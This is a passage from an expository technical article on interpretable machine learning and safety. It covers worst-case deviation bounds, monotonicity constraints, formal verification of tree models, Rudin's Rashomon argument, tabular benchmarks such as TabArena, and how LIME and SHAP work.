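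Random forests and boosted trees often combine hundreds of trees. If one leaf is chosen from each tree so that all the leaves overlap, the prediction is constant in the region they share. There are usually too many of these regions to list, but each one the program checks gives a lower bound on the maximum deviation. To get an upper bound, the program fixes leaves for some of the trees. For each remaining tree, it assumes the most extreme leaf that overlaps the fixed ones, even if these assumed leaves do not overlap with one another. It can then skip any branch of the search whose upper bound is below the largest deviation found so far. If the search is stopped early, it still gives both bounds.

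With a black box that can only be queried, the program has to try inputs and see what comes out. Wei and colleagues apply known results on this kind of search. After $q$ queries, the gap between the true maximum and the best value found is at most of the order of

$$\left(\frac{\ln q}{q}\right)^{1/(v+2)}$$

where $v$ measures how much of the certification set produces nearly maximal values at finer and finer scales. If $v$ is 10, halving this bound takes more than 4,000 times as many queries. The result also assumes that the deviation changes smoothly near its maximum, which nobody can confirm by queries alone. Wei and colleagues prove a better bound for pairs of readable models that are smooth within a few known pieces. Even that bound weakens quickly as features are added, so the practical advantage of readable models comes mostly from the exact methods for trees and additive models.

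### What the search found

Wei and colleagues first tested the method on census data, using models that predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. They assessed an explainable boosting machine against a reference model, an eight-leaf decision tree with 85.0% accuracy. As they enlarged the certification set, the worst-case inputs converged on people with capital losses between $1,598 and $1,759, where the boosting machine's curve for capital losses had an odd dip. The dip is probably an artifact, since people who report capital losses usually have high incomes. The method found it without anyone inspecting the curves.

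The second test used American mortgage applications from 2018. The reference was again an eight-leaf tree. In this scenario, experts had judged the tree sensible, and a lender was considering replacing it with an additive model. The two models' predictions differed most for applicants whose debt payments exceeded 52% of their income and who had requested preapproval. The tree gave these applicants a low chance of approval because of their debt, while the additive model gave them a high one because it put a large positive weight on preapproval requests. Wei and colleagues suggest that an expert might prefer the tree's prediction.

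Conversely, the additive model was far more pessimistic than the tree about some applicants to whom the tree gave a 65% chance. The gap was largest for those with incomes of at most $28,500, debt payments at 52% of income and a loan for the full value of a $120,000 house. Here the additive model looks more sensible, since the tree gives everyone in that leaf the same prediction. A large deviation can therefore be an improvement, and Wei and colleagues advise against choosing models by their maximum deviation, which they treat as a reason to investigate.

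For random forests, each search stopped after two hours and returned the bounds found by then. On the census data, the upper bound fell as the forest grew, probably because averaging over more trees smooths out extreme predictions. Lower bounds became harder to find. The bounds are still informative, which weakens the case for insisting on readable models. However, there may be a gap between a forest's upper and lower bounds, while a single tree would give an exact answer.

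### How much the bound guarantees

A readable model's maximum deviation is easy to compute but not necessarily small. On the census data, trees with 9 or 10 leaves stayed within 0.114 of the reference, while some logistic regressions deviated by more than 0.94. Logistic regressions can deviate this much because the linear function inside them keeps rising or falling beyond the range of the data. On loans from Lending Club, an American online lender, the logistic regression deviated most for an applicant with an annual income of $100 and a debt ratio of 999%.

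It is hard to know how seriously to take such a case. The bound will be too pessimistic if the certification set contains impossible inputs. In the census data, for example, some worst cases were husbands recorded as female, though this contributed little to the deviation. A set that is too small may leave out a patient for whom the model behaves worse than the bound indicates.

Comparing a model with a reference can also miss a problem. If both models learned from the same records, they may share a flaw and make the same wrong predictions. In these experiments, Wei and colleagues trained each reference on the same data as the model it was meant to check. They also warn that a developer could deliberately choose a reference that conceals a danger.

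I think the most serious limitation is that the method bounds outputs, while harm depends on what people do with them.

In the earlier example, the asthma pattern changed a patient's predicted risk by less than 0.02. That was enough to send the patient home, but a search for the largest deviation would miss it and return some bizarre combination of laboratory values instead.

The bound also does not cover changes in how the features relate to the outcome, because it describes only how a model responds to unfamiliar inputs, in regions without data. If a new hospital treats its patients differently, a familiar input may lead to a different outcome, and the model's output will then be wrong even though it is well within the bound.

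### Fixing the direction of an effect

Developers can also rule out some behavior during training. A monotonicity constraint requires that raising a feature, with all others held fixed, never moves the prediction in the wrong direction. For an increasing constraint on feature $j$:

$$x_j \le x_j' \;\Rightarrow\; f(x_1, \dots, x_j, \dots, x_d) \le f(x_1, \dots, x_j', \dots, x_d)$$

Lenders might require that predicted default risk never falls as missed payments increase. Common boosted-tree libraries enforce this by rejecting splits that would break the rule and limiting the values of later leaves. The guarantee holds for every input, whether or not the model is readable. If every feature has a constraint like this, the highest and lowest predictions over a box of inputs, meaning a fixed range for each feature, are at two opposite corners. Two evaluations are therefore enough to bound the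 predictions in that box, however large the ensemble.

Asking a model for monotonicity gives weaker assurance than enforcing it. *Talking Trees* (2025) prompted GPT-5 to build decision trees whose predictions moved only in specified directions as inputs increased. The trees were close to perfectly monotonic, but only the constrained boosting program guaranteed monotonicity.

The loss in accuracy varies a lot. *What's the Price of Monotonicity?* (Koklev, 2025) compared boosted trees with and without monotonicity constraints on five credit datasets, using three software libraries. The table gives averages over the libraries, as percentages of the unconstrained model's score. The Brier score is the mean squared error of the predicted probabilities, so an increase means worse predictions.

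| Dataset | Training cases | Features constrained | Loss of AUC | Increase in Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club | 829,347 | 3 of 8 | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 105,000 | 6 of 10 | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| Taiwan Credit | 21,000 | 9 of 23 | 1.1% | 0.7% |
| Polish Bankruptcy | 7,352 | 41 of 64 | 2.4% | 12.9% |
| German Credit | 700 | 4 of 20 | 0.3% | 0.9% |

The constraints barely reduced performance on the two largest datasets. On the Polish dataset, they made the predicted probabilities much worse but changed the ranking little, so checking only the AUC is not enough. Many of the dataset's 64 financial ratios overlap, and a ratio associated with financial health on its own may have a different effect when the others are held fixed.

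Koklev also deliberately imposed constraints in the wrong direction. This lowered the AUC by 8.6% on average and by 21.2% on Give Me Some Credit, so testing often reveals a mistaken constraint. But a test can only compare a constraint with the data, and in the pneumonia records the correct constraint, that asthma must not lower risk, would have looked wrong.

That constraint would also have been an imperfect fix. Since the data favor a negative effect, training would probably leave the asthma term flat, which has the same drawback as dropping the feature before training.

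Constraining the direction of a feature's effect should reduce accuracy only by a limited amount. A flat effect satisfies the constraint, so the best constrained model should do no worse than the best model without the feature. *The Cost of a Physics Prior Is Bounded by the Ablation Gap* (2026) builds on this relationship and argues that reported losses of accuracy largely reflect which features remain unconstrained and how researchers split the data. A small loss may therefore mean only that other features can substitute for the constrained one.

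### Proving a rule for every input

Monotonicity constraints control direction, but many safety rules concern levels or combinations of features. Formal verification can check such rules on a finished model. Kumar (2026), in *Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading*, applied it to the Christchurch earthquake data, where an earlier study that he co-wrote had edited curves by hand. He wrote down four rules:

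- **Groundwater:** the model must not predict spreading where groundwater is more than 5 meters deep.
- **Shaking:** stronger shaking must never lower the predicted risk.
- **Distance:** the model must not predict spreading more than 2.5 km from a riverbank or similar open face if shaking is below 0.35 g.
- **Flat ground:** the distance rule must hold at least where the ground is almost flat.

Kumar translated each model into a logical formula and gave it to a solver, a program that checks whether any input breaks a rule. The solver either returns such an input or proves that none exists within the stated ranges.

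| Model | Test accuracy | Rules proved |
|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 82.5% | None |
| Boosted trees, three features constrained | 69.3% | Shaking |
| Explainable boosting machine | 80.1% | None |
| Same, shaking constrained | 70.5% | Shaking |
| Same, all four features constrained | 67.2% | Shaking, distance, flat ground |

The readable model broke as many rules as the boosted trees. Constraints helped, but they reduced accuracy far more than in the credit data. Always predicting "no spreading" would be about 58% accurate, since about 58% of the sites did not spread, and fully constraining the model removed more than half of its advantage over that baseline. With only four features, the others could do little to compensate for a constrained one. Some of the lost accuracy may also have been specific to Christchurch, where the strength of shaking may partly indicate location.

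Ordinary testing can miss these violations. Kumar evaluated the boosted trees on a grid of 1.6 billion points and found no violation of the distance rule, but the solver found one in 0.19 seconds. It lay in a strip about 5 meters wide, just past the 2.5 km limit, where the model predicted a 54% probability of spreading. An engineer might reasonably dismiss that violation. A violation of the groundwater rule was much worse, with a predicted 91% probability of spreading where groundwater was 5.65 meters deep. A yes-or-no proof doesn't distinguish between the two violations, but computing the maximum deviation would show which is larger.

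*Quantitative Verification of Fairness in Tree Ensembles* (2025) gives upper and lower bounds on measures of fairness and robustness, rather than only a yes-or-no answer, and these bounds tighten as the search runs. The method works because tree ensembles divide the inputs into finitely many boxes.

Readable models are not always faster to verify. Checks of single rules on the boosted trees took under a second, but one check of the explainable boosting machine took 1,331 seconds because its curves and six pair terms had thousands of steps. Having few pieces helps a solver, but it is not quite what makes a model readable to people. Kumar also stresses that a proof about the model cannot show that the model's predictions about the ground are right.

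Neural networks are harder to verify because they do not divide the inputs into a manageable number of boxes with constant predictions. Researchers compare verification tools for them in an annual competition. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams took part in 2025. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) covers 13 tools, the best of which settled 3,164 problems in the main track.

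Many of these problems involve only small changes to one input, such as whether a classifier keeps its answer when each pixel of an image changes slightly. Some cover a much larger range of inputs, but usually for small networks, such as aircraft collision-avoidance networks with five inputs and 300 neurons. Even problems about small changes can take a long time to solve. In one set of 60,000 problems about image classifiers, a leading tool did not finish 2,994 within the limit of 1,000 seconds per problem.

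The verifiers themselves make mistakes. Eight of the 13 tools, including the winner, gave at least one answer that was incorrect or lacked a required counterexample. Rounding can also make a proof unreliable, because many proofs assume exact arithmetic but computers run networks with limited precision. Ladner and colleagues list a long-term goal of having tools supply a proof that others can check whenever they report that no violation exists. The 2026 competition introduced a format that can describe several networks in one problem, which developers would need in order to compare a new network with a trusted one.

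## How much accuracy does an interpretable model give up?

Trees and additive models are easier to read, edit and check than most other models, but they may be less accurate. Lost accuracy is also a safety problem, because every extra error can harm someone. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that the loss on tabular data is usually close to zero. Benchmarks from 2025 and 2026 partly support her claim for additive models but show a large loss for linear models.

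### Rudin's argument

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, rejects the common belief that a more complex model must be more accurate. Her argument has four steps:

1. A finite dataset usually allows many different models that are about equally accurate. Rudin suspects this because random forests, neural networks and other methods often score alike on the same data, even though they work differently.
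2. If these good models are numerous and varied, some of them are probably close to a simple model.
3. A simple model with about the same accuracy therefore probably exists, although finding it may take a hard search.
4. People can check a simple model, so anyone who wants to use a black box for a high-stakes decision should have to show that it performs better.

The good models form what researchers call the Rashomon set, after Kurosawa's 1950 film in which four characters give conflicting accounts of the same crimes. For a class of models $\mathcal{H}$, let $\hat{h}$ be the model with the lowest average loss $\hat{R}$ on the training data. With a tolerance $\varepsilon$, the Rashomon set is

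$$\mathcal{S}_\varepsilon = \{h \in \mathcal{H} : \hat{R}(h) \le \hat{R}(\hat{h}) + \varepsilon\}$$

If the best tree misclassifies 20% of cases and $\varepsilon$ is 0.01, the Rashomon set contains every tree in the class that misclassifies at most 21%. The Rashomon ratio is the share of the class that belongs to this set.

The hardest step to justify is the inference that if there are many good models, one of them is simple. In *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019) first consider an artificial case in which the simple models are a random sample of the complex ones. Suppose 1% of the complex models are good and 500 models are simple. The chance that none of the simple ones is good is about $0.99^{500}$, or 0.7%.

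Real Rashomon ratios can be far smaller than 1%. *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (Heile, McTavish and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that even large Rashomon sets make up about $10^{-37}$ percent of their model class. At that ratio, the same argument would need roughly $5 \times 10^{39}$ simple models, so random scatter cannot explain why simple models do well.

Semenova, Rudin and Parr also prove a result without random sampling. They assume that every good complex model has a simple model within some distance $\delta$ of it, and that moving from one model to another changes the loss by at most $K$ times the distance between them. The simple neighbor of the best complex model then satisfies

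$$\hat{R}(h_{\text{simple}}) \le \hat{R}(\hat{h}) + K\delta$$

This inequality holds regardless of how many good models there are. A larger Rashomon set only provides more simple models to choose from, so the inequality depends mainly on the assumption of a close neighbor. The paper acknowledges that developers usually can't verify such conditions in practice.

Whether an interpretable model belongs to the Rashomon set also depends on the models it is compared with. *CASHomon Sets* (Ewald, Binder and colleagues, 2026) defines Rashomon sets that span several model classes, such as linear models, trees and neural networks. If one class performs much better than another, the set contains no models from the weaker class. Rudin's argument is therefore a reason to look for a simple model, but developers still have to compare it with the alternatives on their own data.

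Semenova, Rudin and Parr suggest an easy first test, which is to run several standard methods. If the methods all perform about equally well, searching for a simple model is probably worth the effort. The researchers also fitted trees and polynomials of increasing complexity to 52 public datasets. On all 52, training error fell at first and then stayed roughly level, so beyond some point, adding complexity did little to reduce it.

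Rudin has another argument that does not depend on Rashomon sets. She worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, using records from as far back as the 1890s. On a fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance. The team gained more by interpreting the results, correcting the data and refitting the models. If reading a model helps people correct their data, a comparison on a fixed dataset will underestimate what readable models can achieve. But the same corrections could improve a black box, so this is a better argument for using readable models during development than for deploying them.

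### Why noise favors simple models

Whether someone is rearrested within two years or falls ill within one depends partly on events missing from the data. Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023) argue in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* that this randomness helps explain why simple models often do well on data about people.

Some arithmetic makes the idea plausible. Suppose chance flips each yes-or-no outcome with probability $\rho$. A model that had an error rate of $e$ now has an error rate of

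$$e' = e(1-\rho) + (1-e)\rho = e + \rho(1-2e)$$

If 20% of outcomes are flipped at random, two models with error rates of 10% and 15% will have error rates of 26% and 29%, so the gap between them shrinks from 5 points to 3. In general, flipping a fraction $\rho$ of outcomes multiplies the gap by $1-2\rho$, so more models have error rates within a fixed distance of the best model's.

Semenova, Chen and colleagues add an account of how developers respond to noise. They first prove that noise raises the variance of the loss. In the example, the better model's variance, $e(1-e)$, rises from 0.09 to 0.19. Higher variance makes training error a less reliable guide to true error. For $m$ training cases, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every model whose true risk is nearly the lowest possible satisfies

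$$R(h) - \hat{R}(h) \le \frac{2}{3m}\log\frac{N}{\delta} + \sqrt{\frac{2\sigma^2}{m}\log\frac{N}{\delta}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of such models, $\sigma^2$ is the largest variance among them, and $\delta$ is now a small probability. A developer who sees a wide gap between training and validation results will switch to a simpler class, such as shallower trees. A larger share of the models in a simpler class is nearly as good as the best one, so a good model is easier to find.

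The experiments fit this account. As the researchers added noise to four datasets, cross-validation chose shallower trees. On 19 datasets, the Rashomon ratio fell as the trees or linear models became more complex. On 12 datasets, flipping up to 25% of the labels increased the average number of trees in the Rashomon set. The researchers say the evidence linking noise to larger Rashomon sets is mostly experimental, since their theorems cover only parts of the link.

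There are two reasons for caution. First, the number of cases, $m$, is in the denominator of both terms, so a lender with 800,000 past loans can use a complex model even if repayment is quite random. Second, the Rashomon ratio compares models only with the best of their own class, so a class of very simple models could have a high ratio because all its members are equally mediocre. Only validation against more complex models can rule that out.

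### Finding the good trees

A large Rashomon set is more useful if someone can list its members. A hospital could then search the list for a tree that uses only measurements it trusts, or one in which asthma never lowers the predicted risk. But there are about $8.4 \times 10^{18}$ trees of depth 4 on just 20 yes-or-no features, so a program can't find the set by trying every tree.

PRAXIS, the algorithm that Heile and colleagues developed, finds nearly all the good trees without an exhaustive search. It gives each tree a cost, which is the number of training cases it misclassifies plus a penalty $\gamma$ for each leaf:

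$$\text{cost}(t) = \gamma \times \text{leaves}(t) + \text{errors}(t)$$

PRAXIS first uses a fast approximate method to find one good tree. The user sets a budget relative to that tree's cost, such as 3% above it. If the tree costs 100, the budget is 103. For each possible first split, PRAXIS then uses the same fast method to complete the tree on both sides:

1. If the quick completions cost 60 on the left and 45 on the right, the total is 105. PRAXIS discards this split.
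2. If they cost 58 and 42, the total is 100, and PRAXIS keeps the split. It searches the left side for all subtrees that cost at most 61, which is what remains of the budget after the 42 on the right.
3. It then searches the right side in the same way. If it finds a subtree there that costs only 40, it raises the left side's budget to 63 and searches that side again.
4. It repeats the whole procedure within each subtree until it reaches the depth limit or runs out of budget.

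PRAXIS can wrongly discard a split, and so miss a good tree, when its quick completion of a branch is much worse than the best one. This seldom happened in tests. On 22 datasets for which exact methods could list all the good trees, PRAXIS recovered at least 98% of them on average. On one customer churn dataset, it took 35 seconds, while the fastest exact method took more than 34 hours.

These results show that PRAXIS finds the best small trees, but they don't show how those trees compare with a black-box model. A developer has to make that comparison separately.

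The freedom to choose among equally accurate models also permits abuse. A lender could pick the one that makes an embarrassing feature look unimportant. In *Equally Good, Yet Different*, Woźnica, Rogalska and colleagues (2026) studied this risk on 28 datasets with two programs that build models automatically, AutoGluon and H2O. The near-optimal models from H2O differed much more in which features mattered, so its users had more room to select a convenient explanation. An auditor should ask how many models the developer considered and why they chose this one.

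### Recidivism and medical scores

Rudin's best-known example is COMPAS, a proprietary model that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. It uses more than 130 factors. On data from Broward County, Florida, its rates of correct and incorrect predictions were similar to those of a model with three rules, which predicts an arrest within two years for:

- men aged 18 to 20,
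- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offenses, and
- anyone with more than three prior offenses.

The rule list predicts no arrest for everyone else. A program called CORELS found these rules by minimizing the share of misclassified cases plus a penalty for each rule. With a penalty of 0.01, for example, CORELS would add a rule only if it reduced that share by at least one percentage point. CORELS proved in under a minute that no other list of rules scored better on this measure.

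The comparison is limited evidence about complexity because, according to Rudin, experts designed COMPAS without standard machine learning, and people could probably read it if its owner published it. The three rules show that courts gained no accuracy from a secret questionnaire. For the claim about complexity, Rudin relies on other studies, which found that standard and interpretable machine learning methods predict recidivism about equally well.

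Long questionnaires also lead to more data-entry errors. If clerks enter each of 130 factors wrongly 1% of the time, and the errors are independent, about 73% of forms will contain at least one error. A test on clean data would not reveal the resulting loss of accuracy.

Doctors have long used scoring systems, which are short lists of conditions with whole-number points. A program called RiskSLIM builds them from data by searching for the points $b_j$ that minimize

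$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \log\left(1 + e^{-y_i \sum_j b_j x_{ij}}\right) + \lambda \times (\text{number of nonzero points})$$

The outcome $y_i$ is 1 or −1, and each $b_j$ is a whole number from −10 to 10. The first part is the usual logistic regression loss. Rounding the weights of an ordinary logistic regression is quicker but tends to give less accurate scores.

One of RiskSLIM's scores predicts arrest within three years of release. It adds one point for having at least two prior arrests and one for being 18 to 24 at release, and subtracts one for being 40 or older. Two other items also concern prior arrests. A total of 0 points corresponds to a 26.9% chance of arrest, 1 point to 50.0%, and 2 points to 73.1%. Each point multiplies the odds by about 2.7, and a judge can do the calculation by hand.

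In the pneumonia study, the additive model ranked patients about as well as boosted trees did, and both did better than logistic regression. RiskSLIM helped researchers build a World Health Organization questionnaire for adult attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder, but Rudin gives no accuracy figures for the questionnaire.

In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a contest in which entrants had to build a black box that predicts loan default and then explain it. Rudin reports that interpretable models performed just as well as black boxes on these data. An additive model won a prize, although the organizers had not asked for interpretable entries.

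### Where tabular benchmarks stand

Most of this evidence predates the latest models for tabular data. For years, boosted trees were the method to beat. Their main new rivals are tabular foundation models, of which TabPFN is the best known. Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *TabPFN*, explain how it works. Its developers generated about 130 million artificial datasets, each from a random system of causes and effects. They then trained a neural network to take in an entire training table along with a new case and predict the outcome in one pass. In effect, the network approximates an average over the processes $\pi$ that could have produced the table $D$, weighted by how probable each one is given the data:

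$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int \pi(y \mid x)\, p(\pi \mid D)\, d\pi$$

A hospital can use TabPFN without fitting a new model to its own data, but it doesn't get a rule that people can read, because TabPFN computes each prediction from the whole training table using a network with about 7 million parameters.

TabPFN also weakens part of the argument from noise. Semenova, Chen and colleagues assume that noise leads developers to choose simpler model classes, but TabPFN seems to adjust to noisy data without tuning. Zhang and colleagues found that it sometimes beat the lasso, a method for fitting sparse linear models, even on data that satisfied the lasso's assumptions. A simple model may still be just as accurate on noisy data, but a developer no longer needs one to avoid overfitting.

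*TabArena* (2025) compares methods on 51 datasets and updates its results as new ones appear. It uses two measures, which *TabPFN-3* (2026) defines. The Elo rating, borrowed from chess, reflects how often one method beats another, and a lead of 400 points corresponds to ten wins for every loss. Improvability is the percentage by which the best method's error is lower than a given method's, averaged over datasets. These are some of the 2025 results:

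| Method | Elo | Improvability |
|---|---|---|
| RealMLP, a neural network (tuned and ensembled) | 1569 | 6.4% |
| LightGBM, boosted trees (tuned and ensembled) | 1532 | 8.3% |
| CatBoost, boosted trees (tuned) | 1475 | 7.8% |
| TabPFNv2 (tuned and ensembled) | 1414 | 8.3% |
| Linear model (tuned) | 882 | 31.4% |

The linear model trails CatBoost by 593 points, so it should win only about one comparison in 31. If error is measured as 1 minus the AUC, then on a typical yes-or-no problem where the linear model has an AUC of 0.80, CatBoost would have an AUC of about 0.85 and the best method about 0.86. This conversion is rough because results vary widely between datasets and the averages include problems where the answer is a number instead of a yes or no.

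At least for linear models, these results contradict Rudin's 2018 claim that tuning a single algorithm often matters more than the choice of algorithm. In *TabArena*, tuning raised CatBoost's rating by 43 points and the linear model's by 26, while the gap between the two models was 593 points.

Rudin could fairly object that a benchmark runs every method on fixed tables, whereas she has in mind an analyst who spends weeks building meaningful features. Linear models gain a lot from well-chosen features because they cannot discover curves or interactions by themselves. An organization without such an analyst should expect results closer to the benchmark's.

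The best black-box models have also improved since 2025. *TabFM* (2026) reports that its foundation model, without any tuning, beat TabPFN-3 in 75.9% of head-to-head tests on TabArena. In one comparison in *TabAbax* (2026), the best method had on average 32% less error than a tuned linear model and 21% less than tuned CatBoost. Matching boosted trees is therefore a lower standard for a readable model than it was a few years ago. Algorithms' scores also now differ more than Rudin's first step assumes, at least on the mix of problems in these benchmarks.

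Additive models do much better than linear ones. Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking GA2Ms*, tested an additive model with interaction terms on TALENT, another large benchmark. Compared with 29 other methods at predicting numerical outcomes and 32 at classification, it ranked in the top third, with several methods ahead of it.

The loss in accuracy can range from nothing to several points, depending on the problem. On the Christchurch earthquake data, the explainable boosting machine was 2.4 points less accurate than boosted trees.

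Accuracy also depends on which interpretable model is used. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets. When the outcome was a number, explainable boosting machines and symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula, were consistently the most accurate. Methods that explicitly optimize for small models, such as optimal sparse trees, took significantly longer to train. PRAXIS reduces that training time, but a small tree still can't fit a pattern that needs a large one.

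A model may be classed as interpretable and still be hard to read. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, argues that the pair terms in explainable boosting machines are often so irregular that nobody can check them against what experts know. Koike replaced each pair term with a single smooth bump. On six benchmarks, these models were about as accurate as additive models without pair terms and came close to the accuracy of models with the original pair terms. So some of the accuracy that researchers credit to interpretable models may come from details that no reader could check.

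Some developers compromise with a hybrid model, which applies a few interpretable rules to the easy cases and sends the rest to a black box. For example, one recidivism model predicts no arrest for people aged 30 or over with no prior crimes, applies two more rules, and uses a random forest for everyone else.

In *When Interpretability Is Unequally Distributed*, Jabbar Zare, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026) found that models that use readable rules for easy cases and a black box for the rest can send some demographic groups to the black box far more often than others. Adding a limit on this disparity reduced it substantially and barely affected accuracy. Even with this limit, dividing cases this way is a safety problem, because the unusual cases, where a hidden flaw is more likely, go to the model that nobody can read.

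### Images and text

An image's features are individual pixels, so a short rule about them would mean nothing to a reader. Rudin describes networks that compare parts of a new image with parts of training images, called prototypes. Such a network might classify a bird as a clay-colored sparrow because its head and throat resemble those of sparrows in the training images. The prediction is a weighted sum of these similarities. Rudin reports that the networks were approximately as accurate as the black boxes they were based on. A person can see which parts matched but can't interpret how the network computes their similarity.

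A concept bottleneck model first predicts concepts that people have named, then uses only those to predict the outcome:

$$x \rightarrow c \rightarrow y$$

For a chest X-ray, the concepts $c$ might include fluid in the lungs and an enlarged heart. Training requires labels for both the concepts and the outcome. If the last step is linear, a doctor can see how much each concept contributed and correct any that are wrong.

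The bottleneck can leak because concept scores are usually numbers between 0 and 1, and small differences between them can carry information unrelated to the concept. Suppose a network learns to score clear cases of fluid as 0.91 for images from one hospital and 0.89 for images from another. The last step could then use the hospital to predict pneumonia, as the X-ray networks described earlier did, while the doctor sees only that both images show fluid. Forcing each score to be exactly 0 or 1 removes most of this extra information, but it can lower accuracy if the named concepts leave out something important.

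Another approach is to represent the unnamed information separately. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) does this in Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters. Before it predicts a word, the model splits its internal state into about 33,000 named concepts and a remainder. The contributions of the concepts and the remainder add up exactly to the model's score for each possible word, and developers can strengthen or suppress a concept without retraining the model.

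Steerling-8B's average benchmark score was within about 10% of the scores of similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute. It's hard to tell how much of that gap comes from the concepts rather than the shorter training. A cleaner test compared models with and without the concept layer as training compute grew a thousandfold. The layer reduced performance by a small amount that stayed the same as the models scaled, and larger models relied more on the named concepts and less on information outside them.

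This is good evidence that language models can have some forms of interpretability without losing much accuracy. But this form is weaker than a scoring system's. A person can see which concepts led to a word, but not how the model got from the text to those concepts, because an ordinary large network still does that step.

### When is lower accuracy worth accepting?

Suppose a hospital is choosing between a black box and a readable model to detect a disease. The readable model's sensitivity is two percentage points lower, so it misses 20 more cases among 1,000 patients with the disease. But either model may have learned a hidden flaw, like the asthma pattern, that lowers sensitivity by 48 points in a subgroup of 50 of these patients, which would cause 24 more missed cases.

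Let $q$ be the probability that the flaw exists, and let $c$ be the probability that someone who reads the model catches and fixes it. The expected numbers of extra missed cases are

$$\text{black box: } 24q \qquad\qquad \text{readable model: } 20 + 24q(1-c)$$

The readable model misses fewer cases only if

$$qc > \frac{20}{24} \approx 0.83$$

The hospital should therefore prefer the interpretable model only if the chance that the flaw exists and a reader catches it exceeds about 83%. If the flaw is 90% likely and a reader would have a 90% chance of catching it, the combined chance is 81%, and the hospital should prefer the black box.

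The threshold is very sensitive to the numbers:

| Sensitivity lost | Patients in affected subgroup | Chance needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 50 | 21% |
| 2 points | 50 | 83% |
| 2 points | 200 | 21% |
| 5 points | 50 | Impossible |

In the last row, the readable model misses 50 more patients, which is more misses than the flaw could cause. If the readable model is just as accurate, any chance of catching a flaw is enough to favor it, so much of Rudin's case depends on the accuracy gap being close to zero.

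The calculation assumes that no other check, such as a test on the subgroup or monitoring after deployment, would reveal the flaw in the black box. If another check would probably catch it, reading the model adds less. The calculation also counts every missed case equally, although a flaw that concentrates harm on one group may be worse than the same number of errors spread across all patients. The two-point advantage comes from test data that resemble the training data, so part of it may disappear at a new hospital.

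Rudin proposes that regulators forbid black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions whenever an interpretable model performs equally well. Her weaker proposal would require anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. From that report, the hospital would learn how much sensitivity it stands to lose, but it would still have to guess $q$ and $c$. The pneumonia dataset is a poor guide to how often other datasets contain dangerous patterns, because it became famous for its flaws. The discovery of at least three such patterns in it is therefore only weak evidence that $q$ is high.

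## Can explanations of a black-box model do the same job?

A hospital that uses a black-box model for its accuracy can explain the predictions with separate software. If these post hoc explanations exposed hidden flaws as reliably as reading an interpretable model does, nobody would need to give up accuracy for readability. The best-known methods, LIME and SHAP, give each feature a number, called its attribution, for how much it contributed to one prediction.

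### How LIME and SHAP work

LIME fits a simple model that imitates the black box near a single case. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, describe these steps:

1. The program makes thousands of altered copies of the case, for example by deleting words from a document or graying out patches of an image.
2. It runs the black box $f$ on every copy.
3. It gives each copy $z$ a weight $\pi_x(z)$, which is smaller the less $z$ resembles the original case $x$.
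4. It fits a linear model $g$ that uses only a few features, and reports the weights of $g$ as the explanation.

The fit minimizes the weighted squared gap between the two models:

$$\sum_z \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z)\bigr)^2$$

The user has to decide how similar an input must be to the case being explained to count as near it. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that if the black box is highly nonlinear even close to the case, no linear model will match it there.

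*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduces SHAP, which borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. SHAP starts from the average prediction and reveals the features of the case one at a time. Each feature's credit is the change in the expected prediction when that feature is revealed. Because this change depends on the order, SHAP averages the credit over all possible orders.

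Suppose a lender's model predicts a 10% risk of default on average. Given only that an applicant has a low income, the expected prediction is 16%. Given only that she has high debt, it is 14%, and given both it is 30%. If income comes first, it adds 6 points and debt adds 14. If debt comes first, it adds 4 points and income adds 16. The attributions are therefore

$$\phi_{\text{income}} = \frac{6 + 16}{2} = 11 \qquad\qquad \phi_{\text{debt}} = \frac{14 + 4}{2} = 9$$

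The attributions add up to the 20 points between the average prediction and hers. Lundberg and Lee show that only this rule satisfies three conditions: the average and the attributions add up to the prediction, a missing feature gets an attribution of zero, and a feature's attribution never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before.

The software usually fills in the unrevealed features with values from other cases, as if all features were independent. It may then run the model on applicants who could not exist, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years of credit history.

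### What an attribution leaves out

The inventors of both methods largely accept Varshney and Alemzadeh's objection that a post hoc explanation is not the rule that produces the predictions. Ribeiro and colleagues write that an explanation often cannot be completely faithful unless it describes the whole model, and Lundberg and Lee write that the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself. The mismatch between explanation and model can be dangerous. A simple model that imitated the pneumonia network and matched its predictions for 99% of the 14,199 patients would differ on about 142, and those might be the patients the network would wrongly send home.

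Attributions lose information even when they are exactly right. In a second lending model, this applicant's income might always add 11 points to her risk and her debt might always add 9. SHAP would then give the same attributions for her 30% risk under both models. But if her debt became typical, her expected risk would be 16% under the first model and 21% under the second.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a general result of this kind for every attribution method that is complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction over some baseline set of cases. It is linear if, when the model is a sum of one-feature functions, each feature gets the attribution it would get if its function were the whole model. SHAP is complete and linear, and so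 is integrated gradients, a common method for neural networks.

If a model is a sum of one-feature functions $f_j$, these properties allow only one attribution for feature $j$:

$$\Phi_j = f_j(x_j) - \mathbb{E}[f_j(X_j)]$$

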